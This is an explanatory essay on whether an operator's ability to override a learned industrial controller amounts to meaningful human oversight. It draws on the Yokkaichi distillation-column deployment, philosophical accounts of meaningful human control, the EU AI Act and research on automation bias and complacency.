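# Whether human override of a learned controller counts as meaningful oversight

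## What a learned controller is and how people override it

A learned controller is a computer program that moves physical equipment, such as valves, steering wheels or motors, using a rule learned from data or in simulation. Researchers build such controllers for robots, road vehicles and chemical plants. A person called the operator usually supervises the controller while it runs. The operator may be a control-room worker, a driver, a pilot or someone watching a screen remotely, and can normally block, replace or end the controller's commands. Doing any of these is an override.

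Suppliers and users of learned controllers often present a person's ability to override them as human oversight. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant at the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, said that plants still need a human in the loop to make sure AI controls are not "going haywire". Oversight is meaningful, roughly, if the person could really prevent harm. That depends partly on the person and partly on the other safeguards between the controller and an accident. Chemical plants are a good place to start because engineers there quantify their safeguards, and because a learned controller has been moving valves at one plant in Japan since 2022.

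### A tank, a valve and a written rule

A controller can keep the water in a tank at a target level, such as 2 metres. Customers draw water from the bottom, a valve lets water in at the top, and a sensor measures the level. Every second, the controller compares the sensor's reading with the target and adjusts the valve. The new valve position changes the level, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop.

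The simplest useful rule for the valve is a formula:

opening = 50% + 40% × (2 − level in metres)

At 2 metres the valve stands half open. If the level drops to 1.75 metres it opens to 60%, and at 0.75 metres it is fully open and can do no more. The formula has a known flaw. Suppose customers start drawing more water, so that holding the level steady takes an opening of 60%. The level then settles at 1.75 metres and stays there, since only a standing error of a quarter of a metre keeps the valve at 60%. The usual cure is to add a second term that grows for as long as the error lasts, and often a third that responds to how fast the error is changing. With e for the error, the rule becomes

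opening = 50% + K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Yokogawa (2022) traces to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922, runs most ordinary loops in a plant. The plant may also use advanced process control (APC), in which a mathematical model predicts how the process will respond and sets targets for the PID loops. Neither works in all conditions. When rain suddenly cools the equipment, for example, experienced operators often have to halt the automation and set the valves themselves.

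A person can read a PID controller, which is its most important property here. Anyone with the three constants can work out what the valve will do for any history of level readings, including ones that have never occurred.

### What changes when training produces the rule

In reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the controllers discussed here, nobody chooses the 40%. A training program tries out valve movements, usually in a simulator, attaches a cost to each result, and adjusts the controller until the total cost comes down. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the aim as a search for the policy π, a mapping from the state of the process x to the control input u, that minimises

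E[ Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ]

that is, the expected sum over time of a cost φ. For the tank, x is the level (perhaps with the outflow and the air temperature), u is the valve opening, and φ might be the squared distance from 2 metres plus the price of pumping. The engineer writes φ. Training supplies π.

The control rule is not written down in any form a person can read. Engineers can probe it by feeding in a level and looking at the valve position that comes out. But ten measurements with a hundred possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, and engineers will only ever look at a few.

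A learned controller's behaviour is harder to predict outside its training conditions. The PID formula responds predictably to any reading, though perhaps badly. Training shapes a learned mapping only through the states it visited, and some of those states were the wrong ones if the simulator differs from the real plant. Bloor and colleagues distinguish random disturbance within a known model from doubt about whether the model resembles reality. They also point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability, so the control loop may swing ever more widely instead of settling down. Versions with built-in limits typically respect those limits only on average, so a tank could have an acceptable average level and still overflow. Bloor and colleagues consider this insufficient for most engineering systems.

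Suppliers are also cautious about unfamiliar situations, which Yokogawa says its product can handle "to a certain extent". A Japanese project by the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI firm Preferred Networks required the controller to output a signal whenever the plant was operating outside the range covered in training. The project appears in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government collection of cases.

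Finally, the mapping may be fixed or may keep changing. If engineers freeze it before use, earlier tests still apply, at least while the plant stays the same. Other designs keep learning in service. Bloor and colleagues describe a bioreactor controller that trains first on an approximate model and then on the live process, so that it adapts to the real equipment. This adaptation is useful, but it also means that an operator's experience of the controller can go out of date.

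### Four kinds of override

Yokogawa distinguishes AI that suggests targets to operators, AI that enters targets into conventional control loops, and AI that moves the valves directly. Which type a plant uses largely determines what an operator can do to override it.

When the controller only advises, the operator overrides it by refusing a recommendation. If the screen recommends a valve setting of 60% and the operator thinks this is wrong, the operator can leave the valve at 50% by doing nothing, because no command reaches the valve until a person enters it.

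Once the controller is operating the valve, its commands take effect unless the operator intervenes. The mildest intervention is to correct an action while leaving the controller running. The operator lowers a 60% command to 55%, or narrows the range in which the valve may move. A second later the controller gets a new level reading and may well counteract the correction.

An operator can go further and take over manually, disconnecting the controller, reading the level and setting the valve by hand. Because water still flows in and out, somebody has to keep doing this for as long as the tank is in use.

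Stopping the process is different because it is meant to end the need for control. It succeeds if the plant reaches a safe state, in which the hazard is absent and stays absent without further control. For a water tank, this takes little more than closing the inlet. A column of boiling hydrocarbons needs a longer sequence, and an aircraft at cruising height has no safe state within reach.

Operators can refuse a controller's recommendations only where the process is slow. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi said that the company's controllers support control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. Nobody can individually approve a hundred commands a second.

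### The safeguards of a chemical plant

An override by the operator is never the only safeguard in a well-designed plant. Suppose the tank is now a closed vessel holding flammable liquid under pressure. If the pressure starts to climb, the safeguards come into play in roughly this order:

1. The basic control system, the ordinary system that runs the process, tries to bring the pressure back. On a large plant this is a distributed control system, or DCS. PID loops live here, and so does a learned controller.
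2. An alarm sounds, and the operator works out what is wrong and acts.
3. The safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts the process down automatically once the pressure crosses a fixed limit.
4. A relief valve, a mechanical device held shut by a spring, opens and lets the pressure out.

Plants also have interlocks, which block particular commands that could start an accident, whether a person or the control system issues them.

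A safeguard counts as a protection layer if it can stop the accident sequence by itself, whatever the other safeguards do. Engineers compare layers by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard fails when needed. For a shutdown valve that sticks one in every hundred times it should close, this probability is 0.01. For hardware, periodic testing helps support the figure.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred, but HSE does not accept claims of a lower rate. For a control system without a safety role, the lowest failure rate anyone may claim is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The guidance is old (parts of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems,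 were still drafts when HSE wrote it), but the numbers are good enough to show the arithmetic.

A control system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour fails about once every 11.4 years. If an operator backs it up and fails to correct one failure in ten, the interval between uncorrected failures is ten times longer, about 114 years. A shutdown system with an assumed probability of failure on demand of 0.01 extends that interval another hundredfold, to roughly 11,400 years.

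Multiplying like this is valid only if the layers fail independently. If one pressure sensor feeds the controller, the alarm and the shutdown logic, a fault in that sensor disables all three, and the figure of thousands of years no longer holds. HSE therefore wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and designers to account for any sensors, power supplies or maintenance crews they share with it.

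### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant runs a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. The plant, owned by JSR until April 2022 and by ENEOS Materials since then, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Operators need to keep the liquid in the column near a set level to maintain product quality, and they try to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Changes in the weather make both harder. Before the learned controller was introduced, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control and advanced process control (APC) had failed to do this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every fifteen minutes, day and night.

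Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 2018 and tried it a year later on a rig of three connected water tanks. In August 2020 Yokogawa and JSR began to apply it to the column, with a subsidy from METI, Japan's economy ministry. They trained it in a simulator because, according to *スマート保安事例集*, METI's casebook of the industrial safety projects it subsidised, trial and error on the real plant is difficult. Chemical Processing describes the algorithm as learning directly from operating data, but according to the ministries' case summary, the training data came from the simulator and a year of real plant data was used for testing. After training, the engineers checked how the controller would have behaved in past episodes, including past problems, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them.

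Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives the fullest account of what followed. It reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain, or the energy saving unclear, the team went back to training. For the next six months, the controller only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed each one and typed those they accepted into the DCS. This was the mildest kind of override, since a bad recommendation could take effect only if it was accepted by an operator who had been doing the same job by hand.

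From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller moved the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Yokogawa's claim at the time was slightly weaker: only monitoring was needed, and "basically, no human intervention was required." The controller went back into service after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported stable operation through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and a 40% cut in the steam previously used to hold the level. The controller was formally adopted in March 2023 and, according to Sakura, has now been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems.

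Fixed, rule-based limits constrained what the controller could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that the existing interlocks and other safety functions reassured the operators. One plant owner interviewed for the Liaison Council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) was more cautious and would leave only non-critical facilities to AI, because nobody had assessed its reliability well enough.

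In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had no worries because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation. But for these two valves, normal operation had meant a person adjusting them every 15 minutes, a job conventional automation could not do. Switching off the AI is therefore a manual takeover. The column is still hot and full, and staff have to adjust the valves themselves again.

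One of the staff also remembered several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run ended without a takeover, so apparently nobody stopped it. The calls can be read as a healthy sign because they show that the operators were watching. However, the operators had a switch and still checked with a colleague first, and they could not tell from the strange valve movements alone whether the controller had found a good strategy or was malfunctioning.

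Nearly all of this information comes from the company that uses the controller and the company that sells it, Yokogawa, which also sponsored Control Global's coverage. Yokogawa says it checked the model against the government's reliability guidelines, but its project leader and the plant's production engineering manager had both sat on a committee that drew up such guidelines for METI. No outsider has vouched for the result, though the committee work is no reason to disbelieve them, and people with relevant experience are scarce. The accounts also differ slightly. In the 2023 announcement, the proof of robustness is that the same model could stay in use after the maintenance shutdown, but in the later success story, a new version with "even higher stability" started up in April 2022. The later account suggests that engineers revise the controller between periods of use, and the staff add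 that they can return to the current model if the next one disappoints.

Four years without trouble is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If faults arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which is 5% when λ is about 3/T. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so a fault-free record of that length rules out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above one per 11,700 hours or so, which is about sixteen months. The 35-day run alone rules out only rates above one per 280 hours.

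The record also reflects all of the plant's safeguards together. The column had a controller that its engineers had vetted for a year and a half, hard limits on that controller, alarms, interlocks, safety instrumentation, presumably relief valves, and an operator with an off switch. None of the companies' accounts mentions an occasion when an alarm led someone to use the switch, or when an interlock or a shutdown was triggered. The accounts therefore don't show which safeguards made the plant safe or how much the off switch added.

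## What makes oversight meaningful, in theory and in law

The operators at Yokkaichi had a switch that disconnected the learned controller and gave them back control of the two valves. Whether this amounted to meaningful oversight depends on what oversight is for. Some writers mainly want a person to remain answerable for what a machine does, while others want fewer accidents. These aims usually call for the same arrangements, but a switch can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

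### Reasons and responsibility

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but they had no detailed theory of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They adapted both from a philosophical theory of responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

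Tracking means that the system would act differently if the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, were different. The condition therefore covers situations that never arose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies very well by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A learned controller could go wrong in the same way if the column in the simulator only ever cooled because of rain. The controller could learn to treat any cooling as rain, and it might run well for years and then do the wrong thing the first time a steam supply failed.

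An off switch can improve tracking because it lets a reason known only to the operator affect the valves. For example, a maintenance crew working beside the column is a good reason to run it gently. The controller cannot respond to the crew if neither its measurements nor its cost function accounts for maintenance crews, but the operator can if someone has told the control room.

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The equivalent in a plant would be engineers who know they never trained the controller for a blocked drain and expect the operators to catch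 it, while the operators assume the controller can cope. Such a plant fails the tracing condition even though it has a switch and someone formally in charge of it. Yokkaichi looks better, since engineers and veteran operators spent a long time examining the controller before it moved any valves.

Neither condition requires an operator at the controls, since the relevant person may be a designer or a legislator who acted far away and years earlier. An operator's presence is also not enough, because the job may consist of "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from the weapons literature.

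### What the operator needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from the person doing the overseeing. They use "effective" and "meaningful" interchangeably and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their definition an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the risk;
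- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, which here mean wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option because it gives the operator no causal power, whereas a working button that halts an entire production line is a real option, even if an unattractive one. Epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge, but the Yokkaichi operators could not interpret the controller's strange valve movements, so they lacked the knowledge they needed to decide whether to use the switch.

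Self-control depends partly on attention. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even if the person is willing and the controls work. However, a person can act on reflex and still count as self-controlled, as when someone hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot would injure a colleague.

Operators can have the wrong intentions without malice. For example, those who have to file a report after every override may leave the system running because they do not know how they would justify stopping it. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned a colleague before using the switch may have wanted information, or may not have felt entitled to act on their own judgement.

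Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. That is reasonable for a philosophical definition, but a plant owner needs an answer to decide whether to rely on an operator.

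### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of an AI system sufficiently. They assess its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. This can be written as a sum. If a controller fails dangerously λ times a year, an uncorrected failure does harm H, and the operator stops a fraction p of failures in time, then the operator prevents

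λ × p × H

of harm a year, less whatever harm the operator's own mistaken interventions cause. With p at zero, the switch is worthless, however conscientious the person beside it.

This criterion is the most direct of the three, but it is hard to apply to a single plant. At HSE's limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a plant would average about 0.35 failures in four years of running, so one with a useless switch would probably have the same clean record as one with an excellent switch.

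Gaube and colleagues accept that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, so they also list preconditions that people can check in advance. The right information has to be available, and the operator has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The operator also needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that will work in the circumstances. They draw on the work of Sterz and colleagues, and the two lists overlap a lot. Unlike Sterz and colleagues, they treat meeting the preconditions only as a reason to expect less harm. Oversight that met all of them would still have failed if accidents were just as frequent and severe.

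They also spread oversight over several people. The operator acts in real time, developers may study trends and retrain the system, and compliance officers may enforce regulations and contracts. In this wider sense, the Yokkaichi engineers were overseeing the controller when they sent it back for training because they could not explain its behaviour. Doing so may well have prevented more trouble than the switch did.

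### An operator who understands but is too slow

Suppose a learned controller opens a feed valve too far, and the pressure in a closed vessel reaches a dangerous level 40 seconds later. The operator sees the problem at once, understands it and wants to stop the controller. Company procedures make the operator responsible for doing so. But the operator needs 60 seconds to confirm the reading, reach the switch and use it.

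If the measure is harm prevented, the switch has no value against this failure. Sterz and colleagues would reach the same conclusion on the grounds that the operator has no causal power. They note that extreme time pressure can remove this power, as when an override is available for only a split second. The operator is therefore not morally responsible for preventing the accident, even if procedures or a job description assign them that responsibility.

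The plant might still be under meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, if its engineers understand the controller's limits, accept responsibility for them, and have installed an automatic shutdown that closes the valve after 20 seconds. The system would then respond to the same reason that was motivating the operator, and the engineers would be responsible for it, with or without the off switch.

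An operator who knows nothing about the process but always presses the switch within five seconds of a red lamp lighting would do well on the harm criterion, because accidents would become rarer, though an automatic trip wired to the lamp could do the same job. The operator may even have enough epistemic access for Sterz and colleagues, who ask only for the knowledge that the task requires. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the presence of almost exactly this kind of reflexive button-pusher insufficient, and someone else would have to supply the understanding.

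The accounts differ most when nobody is watching. Both Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues define oversight as something people do while supervising a system, so a plant with excellent automatic safeguards and an empty control room has no real-time human oversight. The plant could still be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that self-driving cars that cannot safely deal with pedestrians could remain under control if planners gave them separate lanes.

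An override offered as a safeguard has to be judged first by whether it reduces harm, because that is its purpose. The four conditions can then help identify in advance why an override might fail. Tracking and tracing apply to the whole system of people and equipment, so a system can satisfy both and still have a pointless off switch.

### Oversight and control are different jobs

An operator with a screen and a switch both watches and intervenes. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that people who write about AI often confuse oversight with control. They define control as operational measures, taken beforehand or in real time, that keep a system from failing. They use oversight to mean activities that either belong to management and governance or come after the event, often to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to avoid future failures.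 Oversight that is supposed to prevent harm also needs some form of control.

Fixed limits on a learned controller are control in this sense, and a monthly review of its valve movements is oversight. The operator's role fits neither category neatly. Manheim and Homewood call real-time monitoring "active oversight", although by their definition most oversight does not happen in real time, and they treat intervention as control. They admit that the boundary is partly a management decision. For example, a production line with a human inspector can be described as an automated process that someone oversees, or as one larger system that includes the inspector.

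The distinction is still useful because an operator may be able to monitor a system without being able to stop it, or the reverse. If the screen is informative but the switch doesn't work, the operator can see an accident happening but can't prevent it. An operator with a working switch and an uninformative screen has no way of knowing when to use the switch. A supplier who answers a question about human oversight by pointing to the off switch has therefore shown only that some control exists.

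Manheim and Homewood want developers to argue for their arrangements in detail, naming the risk, the method and the ways it could fail. Merely saying that there is a human in the loop demonstrates nothing, in their view. Where no better measure exists, they suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation rates. For instance, suppose the off switch could in principle deal with 90% of a controller's dangerous failures, the operator notices 70% of those, and the intervention succeeds in 80% of the cases noticed. The override then prevents

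0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50

or about half of the failures, though none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. The figures can also change when the use changes. A self-driving car that depends on an adult taking over in heavy rain loses that safeguard when its owner sends it to collect the children.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, whose 2022 paper on government algorithms covered 41 policy documents, objects to relying on human oversight. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his criticism, there is little evidence that people can reliably combine their judgement with an automated system's to make better decisions than either would alone. Rules requiring oversight may therefore legitimise flawed systems. An organisation that would have hesitated to use an unreliable system can appoint a supervisor, satisfy the rule and go ahead, which could leave people worse off than if there were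 no rule. Green wants institutions to take on more of the oversight, and to produce evidence that people can supervise a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

Critics also find it ironic that organisations often buy an automated system because it is supposed to outperform people, then ask the same people to catch its mistakes. This criticism is weaker at Yokkaichi than elsewhere because the first operators had controlled the column by hand for years. It would become stronger once they retired and their successors had only ever watched the controller run it. Gaube and colleagues describe a central dilemma in which using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

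In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite this work when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers' or organisations' failures. The slow operator is in this position, because the switch shifts blame to the operator without changing the chance of an accident. After the accident, investigators would find a working switch, a trained operator and 40 seconds in which nobody pressed it, and they could easily conclude that the cause was human error.

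The operator has some defence under both philosophical accounts. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person without causal power has no moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a pilot who has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. They argue that responsibility for an accident may trace back to those people if the pilot could not have known that the system would prevent the right action.

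Overseers may sense whether they have a meaningful choice. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. These were the participants' own perceptions, however, and an employer or a court might still blame an overseer who had no meaningful choice.

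The usual reply to these objections is that a person can handle cases the designers did not foresee. This reply has some merit. Automatic limits protect only against situations that someone has specified, and Manheim and Homewood accept that people must stay involved to some extent where the specification is incomplete. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors. Plant operators already stop conventional automation when sudden rain disrupts it.

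But the reply works only if the operator has information the controller lacks and has time to use it. A situation outside the controller's training may be just as new to the operator. The reply also doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, because nobody can have tested the operator on cases that nobody foresaw.

### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure (European Commission, *Article 14*). These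 duties apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking other evidence. Providers have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a modest demand, because someone can know about a bias and still have it. Sterz and colleagues find the clause out of place because it singles out one of many psychological problems, and they describe the article's whole list of requirements as a loose collection. The list ranges from a very specific requirement for a stop button to the phrase "properly understand", which could mean almost anything.

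The stop button has to let the AI system itself "come to a halt in a safe state". This may be enough for a robot arm. At Yokkaichi, however, stopping the AI amounts to a manual takeover, and the column is not necessarily safe just because the software has halted safely.

A learned controller can be classed as high-risk only through Annex III or Annex I of the Act. Annex III lists uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I lists existing product safety laws. Safety components include any part whose failure endangers people or property, so a controller could count as one even if its owner installed it only to save steam.

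The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date generally stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Engineers who retrain a controller between periods of use, as those at Yokkaichi seem to do, would have to decide whether retraining counts as such a change.

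The same amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change "concerning" because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

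The rest of the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. The Regulation covers software that works as a safety component, and IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* identifies its treatment of "self-evolving" systems as the crucial part. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The term "self-evolving" more clearly fits a controller that keeps learning in service than one that engineers freeze before use. Most machines also need an emergency stop, unless it would not reduce the risk.

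Both laws require some evidence about the override. The AI Act's Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's requirements, which include Article 14, and their technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. Machinery manufacturers must keep the results of the tests they used to show conformity. But neither law sets a success rate for the operator or explicitly requires the most useful evidence, which would come from trials in which operators have to stop a failing controller in time. A provider could show that the button stops the software and that the manual includes a warning about automation bias, without measuring whether operators press the button soon enough. Technical standards may eventually require more. Sterz and colleagues expect that, in a dispute, courts will have to decide case by case whether the oversight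 was effective.

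## Whether the operator notices that the controller has failed

An override is useless until the operator realises there is a reason to use it. This can happen in three ways. An alarm may sound, usually because a measurement has crossed a limit. The controller may signal the operator to take over, as some automated cars do when they are about to leave the roads they can handle. Or the operator may notice the problem unprompted.

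Suppose alarms reveal 80 of every 100 dangerous failures and takeover requests reveal another 10. The operator has to spot the remaining 10 unaided. These will probably be the hardest to spot, since they include failures the designers did not anticipate when they set the alarm limits and the conditions for a takeover request.

### How a controller can fail silently

A silent failure produces no alarm and no request to take over. Suppose the level sensor on the water tank sticks at 2 metres while the water is falling. The controller keeps receiving its target reading, so it leaves the valve alone and appears to be working correctly. A low-level alarm connected to the same sensor does not sound. The controller does not request a takeover either, because 2 metres is well inside the range covered in training. The warning signal that ENEOS and Preferred Networks required from their controller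 would catch an unfamiliar reading, but not a familiar reading that is false.

A stuck sensor would make a PID controller fail as well as a learned one. But a learned controller can also misjudge correct readings, like an image classifier that would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. It then acts on the wrong estimate as smoothly as it would on a right one, and the operator has no readable formula for checking the estimate.

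Good control can also hide a fault in the plant. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Suppose the tank develops a growing leak, so that the valve has to open 2 percentage points further each day. Under the simple formula, 50% + 40% × (2 − level), the level falls as the valve opens. It reaches 1.5 metres on day 10, and a low-level alarm set there would sound. With the second, error-accumulating term added, the level stays at about 2 metres for 25 days while the valve goes from half open to fully open. The level starts to fall only after that, when the leak is already two and a half times as large as it was on day 10. A learned controller trained to hold the level would hide the leak in the same way.

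### Bias, complacency and failing vigilance

Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss visible failures. An operator shows automation bias when they accept a normal reading on the controller's screen even though a separate gauge shows the tank emptying. An operator who has more or less stopped looking at the gauge after months without trouble shows complacency. The two overlap, and researchers do not always separate them.

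Vigilance can decline even in operators who don't trust the automation. People who watch for a rare signal get worse at spotting it as the watch goes on, even if they are trying hard. Control-room shifts commonly last eight or twelve hours, but Bainbridge, citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

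The right remedy depends on why the operator missed the failure. A rest break may restore vigilance, but it won't help an operator who believes what the screen shows, and a second gauge won't help one who has stopped checking the first.

### The founding experiments

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator steered by hand, managed the fuel and supervised an automatic system that was supposed to detect and correct engine faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers had to catch. It caught a constant share of the faults for some volunteers, and a share that alternated every ten minutes between about 88% and 56% for others. Volunteers in the constant group caught only about a third of the faults the system missed, while those in the alternating group caught about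 four-fifths. The difference emerged after roughly 20 minutes.

This is awkward for engineers, who want automation to be consistent. But in a second experiment the volunteers only had to monitor, and they detected failures very well under both conditions. Complacency in this sense seems to depend on having other work that competes for attention, and most plant operators have such work.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, the students who had it responded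 about six times in ten, while students who had only the instruments responded nearly every time. Many of those with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

Researchers call a missed event an omission error and a wrongly followed recommendation a commission error. Silent failures mainly lead to omission errors. *Automation*, a report on related research, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, and concluded that having the aid, rather than a general tendency toward complacency, caused the omission errors.

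The same research found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly. Both effects can hold at once. Suppose people without an aid respond to 95% of events, while people with one respond to 99% of the events it announces and 60% of those it misses. If the aid announces a fraction r of all events, the aided group does better when

0.99r + 0.60(1 − r) > 0.95

which requires r to be above about 0.90. An aid that announces 95% of events would therefore be worth having. But it would also have cut people's detection of unannounced events from 95% to 60%, and an operator who is supposed to back up the automation has to deal with precisely those events. A plant owner who measured how well operators spot trouble without the automation, and then used that figure for operators supervising it, would overrate them.

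Professionals make these errors as well as students. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights that offered opportunities for both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable as part of the experiment did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the experimental condition, were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. This correlation was found after the event, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment gives little support to the idea that an employer can make operators vigilant by writing "responsible for monitoring" into a job description. The pilots were also prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been present, so incident investigators have reason to rely on recorded data as well as operators'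 recollections.

Later research has produced broadly similar results. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, reports that higher levels of automation reduce workload but risk lower awareness and more missed failures. Driving simulator studies have found that people brake later when automation fails without warning than when they are driving manually, and that those occupied with something else respond more slowly when lane-keeping fails without warning.

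### Why rare failures are harder to notice

Failures come every few minutes in the laboratory, but in a plant, at HSE's limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, an operator working 40 hours a week would encounter one about every 48 years, which is longer than most careers.

Attention is only part of the difficulty, because rarity also changes what an operator can reasonably conclude from a warning sign. Suppose odd valve movements accompany 90% of a controller's failures but also occur in 1% of its normal hours, because it has found a good strategy that nobody had thought of. If the controller fails in a fraction p of all hours, the chance that an hour with odd movements is a failure is

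0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

If the controller fails once per 1,000 hours, about 8% of odd movements are caused by a failure, and the operator has a good reason to investigate. If it fails once per 100,000 hours, the share is 0.09%. An operator who ignores odd movements will be right more than a thousand times for every time they are wrong, and each uneventful hour will make ignoring them feel more sensible. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned about stopping the AI during its first 35 days might be less likely to call after four quiet years.

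Making a controller more reliable can therefore make its operator more likely to miss a failure. Suppose engineers cut the failure rate to a tenth of what it was, and as a result operators miss half of the failures instead of one in ten. Uncorrected failures then fall by half. Anyone who assumed the old miss rate would expect them to fall by nine-tenths, so the plant would have five times as many uncorrected failures as predicted.

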